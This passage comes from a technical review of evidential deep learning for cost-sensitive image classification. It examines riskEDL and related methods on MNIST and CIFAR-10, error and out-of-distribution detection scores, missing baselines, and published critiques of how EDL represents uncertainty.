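Neither paper gives error bars for these results, and there are so few errors on MNIST that a handful of images can change the ranking. In the 2024 paper, riskEDL made 70 errors with a total cost of about 236, and EDL(p) made 68 with a total cost of about 199. The difference of 37 is less than the cost of classifying a single 0 as a 7, which is 49. The gap of about 250 between riskEDL and the cost-sensitive method equals the cost of only three or four 0s classified as 9s.

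The CIFAR-10 result is stronger. The total cost of riskEDL was about 5,300 lower than the cost-sensitive method's, which is equivalent to the cost of mistaking more than 100 vehicles for animals. A few unusual test images could not produce a gap that large, but a lucky training run might, and only repeated runs could rule that out.

### Detecting the classifier's own errors

In 2021, Sensoy and colleagues also measured how well the entropy of a prediction separates errors from correct answers:

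| Training | MNIST AUROC / AUPR | FashionMNIST AUROC / AUPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC / AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.945 / 0.938 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Cost-sensitive (Khan) | 0.945 / 0.942 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Standard EDL | 0.979 / 0.967 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| riskEDL | 0.996 / 0.992 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.85 |

Standard EDL accounts for much of the improvement here, unlike in the cost results. On CIFAR-10 it raised AUROC by 0.10 over cross-entropy, and riskEDL added another 0.04. Cost-sensitive training of a softmax network did not improve AUROC. The extra gain from riskEDL may come from restraining wrong evidence more strongly rather than from the particular costs.

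This table measures how well each network's entropy detects that network's own errors, so the test differs between networks. If a network learns to classify its most confusing images correctly, its remaining errors may be easier to detect. The AUROC of 0.996 for riskEDL on MNIST is based on about 70 errors.

The good scores are also a little surprising, because an optimally trained second head would make the classifier appear certain when it has no evidence. The jointly trained head was evidently far from that optimum. EDL(p) and EDL(pg) train the head on costs alone, which could bring it closer to the optimum, but the only results reported from the 2024 experiments with costs are accuracy and misclassification cost, which don't show whether it does.

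The 2024 paper examines error detection in the large pre-trained networks that Sensoy and colleagues converted to standard EDL, without misclassification costs. Their published score can be restated as average entropy, as a percentage of its maximum. On CIFAR-10, this rose from 22% before the conversion to 63% after it for misclassified images, but only from 3% to 5% for correctly classified ones. On ImageNet, it rose from 40% to 64% for misclassified images and stayed at about 18% for correctly classified ones.

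They also combined a CIFAR-10 network with a CIFAR-100 network into a classifier for all 110 categories by concatenating their logits. With the original softmax networks, accuracy was 62.4% and the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.323. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the combined classifier tended to be more uncertain when it was right than when it was wrong. After EDL training, accuracy was 73.5% and AUROC was 0.782. This test favours EDL because its loss depends on the level of the evidence, whereas the overall level of softmax logits is arbitrary, so two separately trained softmax networks have no common scale. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how a single softmax network compares with EDL.

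### The missing baseline

None of the networks in either cost experiment applies the minimum-expected-cost rule. The cross-entropy and standard EDL networks choose the most probable class, which treats all errors as equally costly. Comparing them with networks trained with the cost matrix shows that using the costs helps, but not that training is the best place to use them. The obvious control would apply the rule to the probabilities from the same cross-entropy or EDL network, which takes one multiplication by the cost matrix and no further training.

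Karthik and colleagues tested this control on a related problem. They trained an 18-layer network with ordinary cross-entropy on two large image collections, one of them a fine-grained set of plants and animals. They measured the cost of a mistake on a tree of categories, as the height of the lowest branch that contains both the true and the predicted class. Mistaking a car for a bus therefore has a lower cost than mistaking it for a lamppost. They compared the test-time rule with five methods that build the tree into training.

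Averaged over all test images, none of the five methods clearly improved on plain cross-entropy. For example, on the plant and animal images, cross-entropy had an average cost of 0.960, while a method that spreads each label over neighbouring classes had an average cost of at least 0.976 at the settings closest to ordinary labels. The test-time rule reduced the cost slightly, with almost no loss of accuracy. It improved the ranking of the alternatives much more, so the top five or top twenty classes were closer to the true one.

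A theorem in the same paper explains why the rule changed the first choice so rarely. If a class i has a probability above 0.5, it also has the lowest expected cost under any tree of this kind. Suppose the lowest common branch of i and another class j has height h. Classes outside that branch are equally far from both, so they do not affect the comparison. Within the branch, choosing j costs at least h × p_i, while choosing i costs at most h × (1 − p_i), which is smaller. Modern networks often give their first choice a probability above 0.5, in which case the rule does not change it.

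The theorem depends on symmetric costs, so it does not apply to the matrices that Sensoy and colleagues used. Between a cat and a truck, as calculated earlier, "cat" has the lower expected cost only when its probability is above 5/6. Between two digits six apart, such as 1 and 7, the higher digit has the lower expected cost only when its probability is above 6/7. The rule could therefore lower costs much more here than in the experiments with category trees.

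The rule's benefit depends on the quality of the probabilities. If a network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.99 on a group of images, a fifth of which are trucks, the rule still chooses "cat" and doesn't lower the cost. A fair test would first calibrate the softmax outputs, for instance with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen on held-out images. In Karthik and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.3% to 1.4% for cross-entropy on the plant and animal images. Building the tree into the training sometimes made calibration much worse. At one setting, the label-spreading method had a gap of 59% on the other collection, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 11%.

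EDL(p) uses the same evidence as standard EDL and can overturn a lead of at most ten units, yet it reduced the cost per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from 2,820 to 710. At least about three quarters of the original cost must therefore have come from images on which the leading class was at most ten units ahead. The standard EDL probabilities already reflected uncertainty about these images, so applying the minimum-expected-cost rule to them could have changed many of the same decisions.

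It might also have changed too many. Suppose the network outputs ten units of evidence for "cat" and none for any other class. With one prior count per class, "cat" has a probability of 11/20 and the four vehicle classes together have 4/20. The expected cost is then 10.25 for choosing "cat" and 8.15 for choosing "truck", so the rule selects a vehicle even though the network found no evidence of one. If such images are almost always animals, the uniform prior counts lead to the wrong choice, and a second head trained on real labels would do better. This could be an advantage of EDL(p), but it would need to be tested in a direct comparison.

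### Can training for costs beat deciding by costs?

If a model can represent the true class probabilities and has unlimited data, cost-agnostic and cost-sensitive training lead to equally good decisions. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, prove that this doesn't always hold for small models.

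Their example has two equally common classes, −1 and 1, and two features. The second feature, x_2, is uniform between 0 and 1, and the first, x_1, follows a normal distribution with mean y × x_2 and standard deviation x_2, where y is the class. The true probability of class 1 works out as

1 / (1 + exp(−2 x_1 / x_2))

If missing class 1 costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, the rule that minimizes the expected cost is to choose class 1 whenever x_1 > −1.96 x_2. The boundary is a straight line whose slope depends on the costs.

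A linear model trained with cross-entropy cannot learn this line. Reversing both the sign of x_1 and the class leaves the data unchanged, so the best linear model ignores x_2 and bases its output on x_1 alone. Applying the costs afterwards moves the threshold on x_1 but does not tilt the boundary. With a threshold of −1, for example, the model would raise an alarm at x_1 = −0.9 and x_2 = 0.1, where class 1 is practically impossible, but raise no alarm at x_1 = −1.5 and x_2 = 1, where class 1 has a probability of almost 0.05. The same model can learn the line if it is trained with a suitable cost-weighted loss, because it then has to get only the decision right, not the probabilities.

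A larger model could learn the ratio x_1 / x_2, and a threshold on its output would then be enough. Finocchiaro and colleagues also found a gap on most of the standard classification data sets they tried, particularly with very simple models. They do not recommend cost-sensitive training in general, because a network that outputs good probabilities can serve many users with different costs. A cost-trained network must be retrained whenever the costs change, although for EDL(p) only the second head needs retraining.

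LeNet is a small network for CIFAR-10, so training for costs may have an advantage there. The second head of EDL(p) uses all 1,000 features from the layer below the outputs, whereas the minimum-expected-cost rule uses only the ten probabilities. The head can therefore learn a new decision boundary, while the rule can only shift the existing one. But this advantage doesn't require a Dirichlet distribution. One could add a second output layer trained on costs to a frozen softmax network in the same way, and comparing it with EDL(p) would show how much the evidence contributes.

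### When the costs are uncertain

Sensoy and colleagues assume that the cost matrix used in training also applies when the model is used. But a hospital may know only roughly how much worse a missed tumour is than an unnecessary follow-up. With two classes, each probability distribution over the possible costs gives a training loss. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, where c lies between 0 and 1, and let p be the predicted tumour probability. Deciding "tumour" minimises the expected cost whenever p exceeds c, so a healthy patient incurs a cost of c for every value of c below p. If all values of c are equally likely, the average cost is p²/2 for a healthy patient and (1 − p)²/2 for one with a tumour.

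This is half the squared error. Weighting the values of c by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead gives −log(1 − p) and −log p, which is cross-entropy. So the standard losses already correspond to assumptions about costs, and cross-entropy gives the most weight to cases in which one kind of error has a much higher cost than the other.

*Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) derives losses of this type from several distributions over the costs, including the Beta family, which is the two-class version of the Dirichlet. A Beta distribution can concentrate the weight around a user's rough estimate. In experiments with deep networks, Beta losses gave lower misclassification costs than cross-entropy, label smoothing or focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that emphasises hard examples. They also improved accuracy, squared error and AUROC. This makes it more plausible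 that riskEDL's higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2021 was not due to chance, although the losses differ.

The Beta losses are smallest when p equals the true probability, as long as the distribution gives some weight to every cost ratio. A user can therefore train with approximate costs and apply the exact ones at test time. The riskEDL loss does not have this property, because its cost term shifts the evidence away from the class frequencies. However, the Beta losses cover only two classes, for which a single number describes the relative costs, while the cost matrices for MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 90 separate costs.

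## What does the cost-aware classifier do with unfamiliar inputs?

A digit classifier that receives a letter still outputs a digit, although no digit is correct. Cost-aware training should make it choose a digit with a low misclassification cost. If the letter produces little evidence, the prior counts γ make up most of the total c + γ and determine the decision. Training has moved these counts towards low-cost classes, so the classifier defaults to one of them.

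Defaulting to a class with a low misclassification cost is a different task from detecting that an input is unfamiliar. A digit classifier could read every letter as a harmless digit without warning its user. It could also flag every letter as uncertain while still predicting a digit with a high misclassification cost. The two tasks can also conflict, because a strong default requires very unequal prior counts, whereas detection by entropy requires nearly equal probabilities.

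### The default class

The cost matrix determines the default class, which is the one with the lowest expected cost when an image provides no evidence. If the ten MNIST digits are equally common, the default is "2", with an expected cost of 3.3. The expected cost is 4.5 for "0" and 28.5 for "9", because reading a digit too high has a much higher cost than reading it too low. On CIFAR-10, the default is a vehicle, because each of the four vehicle classes has an expected cost of 6.3 and each of the six animal classes has an expected cost of 20.5.

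A fully trained second head puts all K prior counts on the default class. The classifier then always assigns that class to an input with a vacuity above 0.5, because such an input has fewer than K units of evidence in total. The mechanism fails when a letter resembles a digit. If a capital I produces 40 units of evidence for "1", the vacuity is only 0.2, and the classifier chooses "1", with 40 counts, over the default "2", with 10.

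Standard EDL with the minimum-expected-cost rule has the same default without a second head. When there is no evidence, it also selects "2" for MNIST and a vehicle for CIFAR-10. A trained prior could improve the choice for inputs with some evidence, but it learns that choice from digits, not letters.

### The two heads away from the training data

A network also outputs the prior counts γ(x). Every loss term that trains them uses a labelled training image, so no part of the loss rewards a decision with a low misclassification cost for a letter. Whether the second head makes such a decision depends on how it extrapolates, and the evidence head's output for a letter also depends on extrapolation. Pandey and colleagues say that evidential models should produce high vacuity on unseen inputs, but *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi,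 2026) argues that standard EDL is systematically overconfident on them.

Research on ordinary networks gives some reason to expect a stable default prediction for unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions on familiar and shifted data for eight data sets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards a constant, which was often close to the single prediction that would minimise average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For cross-entropy, that prediction is the list of class frequencies in the training data.

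The proposed explanation is that the network's later layers respond to particular directions, and features from unfamiliar images line up with those directions less well than features from training images do. The signal from unfamiliar images would then shrink from layer to layer, and the constant terms, or biases, would dominate the output. If the cost-aware classifier's features g(x) shrink towards zero in this way, the prior counts γ approach K · softmax(b), which is the same for every such input.

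The best constant output for each head follows from the 2021 loss. For the second head, this output places all ten prior counts on the class with the lowest average cost, the default described above. For the evidence head of standard EDL, with ten equally common classes, the best constant output is about 0.9 units of evidence in total, which gives a vacuity of 0.92. Adding the riskEDL cost term with the MNIST costs lowers the total to less than 0.1 units. Without the KL penalty, the best constant output is unlimited evidence shared equally among the classes, because a network that ignores its input can still learn that all ten are equally common. This agrees with Pandey and colleagues, who attribute EDL's caution far from the training data to the prior and the KL penalty.

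The calculation shows where an evidential network would end up if it behaved like the networks that Kang and colleagues studied. They tested cross-entropy, squared error and a loss for continuous outputs, but no evidential loss. The best constant is also different for EDL(p), because the loss weights each training image by the image's vacuity. The second head therefore learns the class with the lowest expected cost for hard training images. If most of these are unclear 4s and 9s, the default may be a 4 or a 5 instead of a 2.

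Kang and colleagues also used the effect to produce cautious decisions. Their classifier could name a class or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained one network to predict the reward of each option. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains. On four image data sets, this network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never abstained. The network also received a higher reward than the standard classifier, by a margin that grew as the images became less familiar.

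That result supports the general idea of building caution into the constant output, but the cost-aware evidential classifier cannot abstain, so its most cautious output is still a class. The theory and experiments of Kang and colleagues also concern shifted inputs that keep a correct label, such as a noisy photograph of a car. A default that works for blurred digits may therefore be unsuitable for letters. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the reversion occurs, and that it fails for some inputs, including adversarial ones.

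### Costs for an input of no known class

The cost matrix has no row for letters, so "low-cost" has no clear meaning for them. Reading a capital B as a 2 instead of an 8 has a lower cost only if the consequences happen to resemble those of misreading a digit. On FashionMNIST, category 2 is "pullover", so the classifier would label a letter "pullover" by default, and nothing in the cost matrix suggests that this is better than "bag".

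The CIFAR-10 costs extend more naturally to unfamiliar inputs, because they depend on whether an object is an animal or a vehicle. Suppose an unfamiliar photograph shows a new kind of animal or vehicle, and the group costs still apply. Naming a vehicle by default then has a lower average cost than naming an animal only if more than about 16% of the unfamiliar objects are vehicles. In a nature reserve, this default would cost ten times as much as naming any animal for nearly every new species.

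Some classifiers treat unknown inputs as a separate class, with an extra output for "I don't know". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes such models for open-set recognition, the task of handling classes that were absent from training. A designer could give the extra class its own row and column in the cost matrix. But these models usually learn the extra output from OOD examples, and Sensoy and colleagues argue that collecting a representative set of these is impractical for real applications. They consider it an advantage that standard EDL needs no OOD examples, but this also means that its training does not account for the cost of an unknown input.

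### Entropy falls when the default takes over

The three-class example used earlier, where class 3 is usually the lowest-cost decision, shows the conflict between choosing a default and detecting an unfamiliar input. The table compares one prior count per class with a fully trained head that places all three counts on class 3. Entropies are in nats (natural logarithms).

| Evidence | Vacuity | Entropy, equal prior counts | Entropy, all prior counts on class 3 |
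|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.60 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| (40, 0, 0) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| (49, 49, 49) | 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Vacuity is the same under either prior because the prior counts always sum to K, but entropy changes. For an input with no evidence, the cost-aware prior lowers entropy from its maximum of 1.10 to zero, which is below the value for an input with 40 units of evidence for one class. A user who flags high-entropy predictions would then check the well-supported input before the unfamiliar one.

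Real prior counts may be less extreme. For example, with no evidence and prior counts of (0.5, 0.5, 2), the entropy is 0.87. Still, the more heavily the second head weights a default, the more certain the classifier appears when it has no evidence.

Even with equal prior counts, entropy does not distinguish strong but conflicting evidence, as in the last row of the table, from no evidence. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) calls the uncertainty from conflicting evidence dissonance and the uncertainty from a lack of evidence vacuity. More recent comparisons, such as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), use vacuity to score evidential networks.

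The classifier can avoid this conflict by using c + γ to choose a class, and using either the vacuity or the entropy computed from c + 1 to decide whether to warn its user. The evidence network is frozen in EDL(p) and EDL(pg), so their warnings would be exactly as reliable as those of standard EDL.

Sensoy and colleagues do not make clear which entropy they used in their 2021 experiments. They first define the entropy of an evidential network with a uniform prior, which gives Dirichlet parameters c + 1. In the experiments, they use the mean of Dirichlet(c + γ) as riskEDL's predictive distribution for classification and describe their uncertainty value only as the entropy of the predictions. This suggests that they computed the entropy from c + γ, but the wording does not rule out c + 1.

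The answer affects what their results imply about the default. They report that riskEDL's entropies on unfamiliar inputs were closer to the maximum than those of the other networks. If these entropies were computed from c + γ, the second head must have spread the prior counts fairly evenly. Suppose that one of ten classes has 3 prior counts and the other nine share the remaining 7. With no evidence, the entropy is 2.15, or 93% of its maximum, and the classifier still picks the favoured class. But 2.3 units of evidence for any other class are enough to change that choice. If the entropies were instead computed from c + 1, they don't show anything about the default.

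### Letters and unfamiliar photographs in 2021

Sensoy and colleagues tested the networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST with letters from notMNIST, and those trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other categories. They measured how well entropy separates these inputs from familiar ones:

| Training | MNIST AUROC / AUPR | FashionMNIST AUROC / AUPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC / AUPR |
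|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.972 / 0.975 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Cost-sensitive (Khan) | 0.961 / 0.965 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Standard EDL | 0.97 / 0.970 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| riskEDL | 0.993 / 0.993 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

RiskEDL has the best or joint best score in every column, but its lead over standard EDL varies. On CIFAR-10, standard EDL improves on cross-entropy, and adding misclassification costs brings no further gain. On MNIST, only riskEDL improves on cross-entropy. Cross-entropy's high score on MNIST also shows that an ordinary softmax network can be noticeably less confident about letters than about digits, as expected from the reversion to class frequencies.

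RiskEDL's gain on FashionMNIST seems more likely to come from the way the cost term limits evidence for wrong classes in general than from the particular costs used. The reused digit costs contain no useful information about clothes, yet AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.96. Cost-sensitive softmax training, which used the same cost matrix but did not limit evidence, gained only 0.03 over cross-entropy on FashionMNIST and lost 0.011 on MNIST.

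The familiar images in this test were only those that each network had classified correctly. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) show in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-classified Samples* that this choice raises the scores. They trained a softmax network on CIFAR-100 and used TinyImageNet for the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.847 against correctly classified images but only 0.506 against misclassified ones, so the network was about as uncertain about images it misclassified as about unfamiliar ones. With all the familiar images included, the AUROC was 0.756. DEAR, an evidential method for recognising actions in video, showed a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 0.893 against correctly classified videos and 0.568 against misclassified ones.

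The AUROC for all familiar images is the average of the two separate values, weighted by the share of images in each group. This makes it possible to estimate how much the selection could matter in 2021. If the misclassified images had been indistinguishable from the unfamiliar ones, including them would give approximately these values:

| Training | FashionMNIST, published | FashionMNIST, all images | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, all images |
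|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Standard EDL | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| riskEDL | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

On MNIST, where about 1% of the images were misclassified, the change would be less than 0.01. The ranking stays the same in all three cases, so the selection does not explain the advantage of the evidential networks. A user would still see more false alarms than expected from the published scores, because a deployed classifier cannot remove its own errors before the test.

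Whether these alarms are false depends on the purpose. Cen and colleagues favour a task in which the classifier should reject both unfamiliar inputs and its own errors, since its answer is wrong in either case. That test is more useful for a user who wants to avoid costly decisions. It would include the misclassified images among those to be rejected, whereas the 2021 experiment leaves them out of that group and measures error detection separately.

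The CIFAR-10 score of 0.99 looks unusual because the same standard EDL network had an AUROC of only 0.81 for separating its errors from its correct answers. The network must have been much more uncertain about most CIFAR-100 images than about many of its own errors, even though CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar-looking photographs. In the softmax experiment by Cen and colleagues, the corresponding scores were nearly equal, at 0.847 and 0.857. Sensoy and colleagues don't explain the difference or report repeated runs, so the 0.99 score needs independent confirmation.

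### Fine-tuned networks in 2024

In the 2024 paper, Sensoy and colleagues also used unfamiliar inputs to test the three pre-trained residual networks they had converted to standard EDL. They plotted the share of predictions with an entropy below each value and computed the area under this curve, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. A smaller area means higher uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs, the area fell from 0.759 to 0.425 for the CIFAR-10 network, from 0.55 to 0.104 for the CIFAR-100 network and from 0.475 to 0.302 for the ImageNet network.

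Subtracting the area from 1 gives the average entropy as a share of its maximum. In per cent, before and after the conversion, the averages were:

| Network | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 → 5 | 22 → 63 | 24 → 58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 → 20 | 36 → 81 | 45 → 90 |
| ImageNet | 19 → 18 | 40 → 64 | 53 → 70 |

Entropy rose far more on unfamiliar images than on correctly classified ones, as it had on the networks' errors. For CIFAR-10, the gap between the two groups grew from 22 to 53 percentage points. This is good evidence that the EDL loss can improve a network larger than LeNet without training it from scratch, although the comparison did not include a network given ten more epochs of ordinary training.

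Averages do not show how well a threshold would work. An average of 58% could mean that almost all unfamiliar images have moderately high entropy, or that a little over half have maximum entropy and the rest have zero, meaning the network is fully confident about them. An AUROC would help to distinguish these cases, but the 2024 paper reports one only for detecting the combined CIFAR classifier's errors.

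The CIFAR-10 network was also slightly more uncertain about its errors than about unfamiliar images. This test used the same two image collections as in 2021, and its result is closer to the pattern Cen and colleagues found than to the earlier LeNet result. High entropy indicated an unreliable prediction but did not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar but difficult ones.

The choice of unfamiliar images makes the ImageNet result harder to interpret. Sensoy and colleagues used CIFAR-100 photographs enlarged to ImageNet size. Several CIFAR-100 categories, such as beavers and tractors, are also ImageNet categories, so some of these images had a correct answer and a confident prediction could have been justified. These images were unfamiliar mainly because of their low resolution. The paper does not specify the source of the unfamiliar inputs for the CIFAR-100 network, which had the highest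 entropy on such inputs.

None of these three networks used misclassification costs, and the 2024 experiments with riskEDL, EDL(p) and EDL(pg) include no results for OOD inputs. The only direct evidence on how cost-aware classifiers handle unfamiliar inputs is therefore the 2021 riskEDL scores, which measure detection. Neither paper reports which digits the classifier chose for the letters, so the default decision remains untested. Counting those choices would require only the existing networks and the notMNIST images. Comparing them with the choices of standard EDL under the minimum-expected-cost rule would show whether the second head improves on a uniform prior.

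## Is low evidence a reliable sign of an unfamiliar input?

The detection scores of 2021 show only that most letters received a higher uncertainty value than most digits. Calling that value epistemic uncertainty implies that it measures uncertainty due to a lack of relevant training data, and so falls as such data are added. Several papers since 2022 argue that EDL losses do not train a network to output such a value. Low evidence can still rank inputs well by familiarity, but this depends on how the network happens to behave away from its training data. The most dependable remedies measure familiarity using something other than the EDL loss.

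### What a label can teach

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) contrasts learning a probability with learning a Dirichlet distribution over probabilities. A learner can discover that a coin lands heads 60% of the time because squared error and cross-entropy are smallest, on average, when the prediction matches the true frequency. Losses with this property are called proper scoring rules. They work because the tosses are drawn from the probability that the learner has to find. Fitting a Dirichlet distribution in the same way would require a sample of different probabilities, but the coin has only one. The distribution is supposed to express the learner's belief about that probability, and no label records what the belief should be.

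Averaging a loss over the Dirichlet distribution, as two of the three 2018 losses do, also rewards certainty. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss is never larger at the mean of a distribution than its average over the distribution. If 60% of the tosses are heads and the mean prediction is 0.6, the expected squared error is

0.48 × (1 + 1/(S + 1))

This falls from 0.528 at a strength of 9 to 0.485 at a strength of 99. The formula is the same after ten tosses as after ten thousand, so the learner's best output in both cases is complete certainty.

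Bengs and his co-authors require two things of a suitable loss. As the sample grows, the average uncertainty of the best output must never rise and must at some point fall, and with unlimited data the distribution must shrink to the true probability. A loss without a KL penalty fails the first requirement because its best output is a single point at every sample size. They conclude that a penalty with too small a weight still fails the first requirement, and one with too large a weight fails the second. A weight that decreases with the sample size might satisfy both, but then the designer would be setting the uncertainty by choosing the weight.

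The coin simulation by Bengs and colleagues supports their argument less well than their theory does. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a fair coin, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, where 9.97 bits is the maximum. The loss they analyse adds a penalty for each toss, so extra tosses should not change the balance between fit and penalty. The published values instead depend on the number of tosses divided by the weight. For example, 100 tosses at a weight of 0.1 and 10,000 tosses at a weight of 10 both give 6.53 bits. A single penalty for the whole sample would produce this pattern, but that amounts to a form of Bayesian updating, in which uncertainty falls as data accumulate, as it should.

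*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three authors, concludes more generally that there seems to be no loss that compares a distribution over probabilities with a single label and is smallest only for the right distribution. To see one reason, suppose that a coin's probability of heads is drawn from a Beta distribution, the two-class Dirichlet, and the coin is then tossed once. It lands heads half the time whether the parameters are (1, 1) or (10, 10), so a loss that compares a prediction with only the toss cannot distinguish the two. The paper concludes that learning a distribution over probabilities has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then affects the amount of uncertainty.

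### A target for the uncertainty

The impossibility result doesn't rule out training a network against another distribution, if someone can supply a meaningful one. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a reference distribution, which describes how predictions for a given input vary across ordinary classifiers trained on many different training sets of the same size from the same source. They acknowledge that it isn't a ground truth, since it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser.

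The EDL losses differ from this reference in different ways. The marginal likelihood loss depends only on the mean, so it cannot determine the strength. For example, with one prior count per class, a ten-class prediction of 0.82 for one class and 0.02 for each of the others requires parameters of at least (41, 1, …, 1), but (410, 10, …, 10) gives the same loss. The network's starting weights and the course of training determine which it outputs. The expected losses determine the strength, but without a penalty they push it to infinity.

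Adding a KL penalty makes training more stable. Jürgens and her co-authors show that the penalty also acts as an "uncertainty budget", because its weight fixes the total uncertainty over all training examples. Their theorem about this case is weak. They prove only that for any data source there is some weight and some input for which the output differs from the reference, so a well-chosen weight might still bring the output close to the reference.

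Jürgens and colleagues tested this on a problem with one feature, x, and two classes. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of class 1 was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back. They used 100 fresh training sets to obtain the reference distribution. Without a penalty, the network trained on the expected loss gave very narrow intervals. A penalty widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for x between 0.5 and 1, where there were no data. Changing the penalty weight between 0 and 0.5 did not remove the mismatch. They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights. With the unpenalised marginal likelihood loss, the Dirichlet parameters varied widely between runs.

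### Uncertainty that does not fall with more data

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the best output exactly for a widely used loss, the expected cross-entropy plus λ times the KL divergence from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. If class k has a true probability of η_k for an input, the best parameters are

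α_k = 1 + η_k / λ

The strength is therefore K + 1/λ for every familiar input, and the vacuity is K / (K + 1/λ). With ten classes, the vacuity is 0.91 for λ = 1 and 0.001 for λ = 0.0001. Neither formula includes the number of training examples, so in the one-feature experiment, where λ was 0.01, the target strength was 102 with both 100 and 1,000 examples.

Trained networks behaved similarly. Shen and his co-authors trained several EDL methods on samples of increasing size and found that test accuracy rose while epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which depends on the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although the class overlap it is meant to reflect is a property of the data.

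The formula also clarifies the earlier dispute about the penalty weight. According to Shen and colleagues, two proofs in the 2022 paper treat the differential entropy of a single point as zero, when it is minus infinity. Correcting this error invalidates the claim about small weights but strengthens the claim about large ones, because the distribution never shrinks to a point at any fixed positive λ.

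For a coin, a simple fix is to set λ to 1/N after N tosses. The strength is then K + N, as in the urn example, where each draw adds one count. For images, the strength should instead depend on the number of training images similar to the input, because a million photographs of cats provide little evidence about a truck. The EDL loss contains no estimate of that number.

### When class overlap looks like ignorance

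Carlotti and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They show that EDL training is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a model that gives every training example its own class probabilities and its own prior. The model does not pool evidence across examples, so the network's predicted uncertainty is no lower after training on a thousand similar images than after training on one. They conclude that standard EDL mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, and that this makes it overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

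Both derivations assume a penalty on the evidence for all classes. The 2018 method exempts the true class and usually uses squared error, so its best output is different. The following values are for a group of two-class images that look alike to the network, with unlimited data and a penalty weight of 1:

| Share of the rarer class | Vacuity, cross-entropy and full penalty | Vacuity, 2018 loss |
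|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.89 |

With the 2018 loss, vacuity depends strongly on class overlap. If a familiar kind of image belongs to each of the two classes half the time, its vacuity is 0.89, close to the value of 1 for an input with no evidence. More data would not lower it. A user who treats high vacuity as a sign of an unfamiliar input would therefore flag these images by mistake.

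Yoon and Kim (2025) show in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* that standard EDL can fail to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. They trained it on a mixture of clean MNIST digits and deliberately ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. The epistemic uncertainty values for ambiguous digits and clothing overlapped considerably, even though the network had seen thousands of ambiguous digits during training.

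The claim that standard EDL is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs is harder to support. The formula describes the best output for inputs like those in the training data, but it does not constrain the output for unfamiliar inputs such as a letter or a house number. In Carlotti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, standard EDL gave the most cautious predictions of all the methods on unfamiliar images. The squared distance of its predictions from equal probabilities was 0.10 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, compared with 0.52 and 0.42 for an ensemble. However, it was also uncertain about many familiar images. Its average accuracy was only 75%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs, so some runs had evidently trained badly.

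### Why low evidence can still detect unfamiliar inputs

Detection only requires scores that rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues concede this and suggest that it explains EDL's good results. A vacuity of 0.3 may have no meaning as an amount of ignorance, but a threshold of 0.3 works if most familiar images score below it and most unfamiliar ones score above it.

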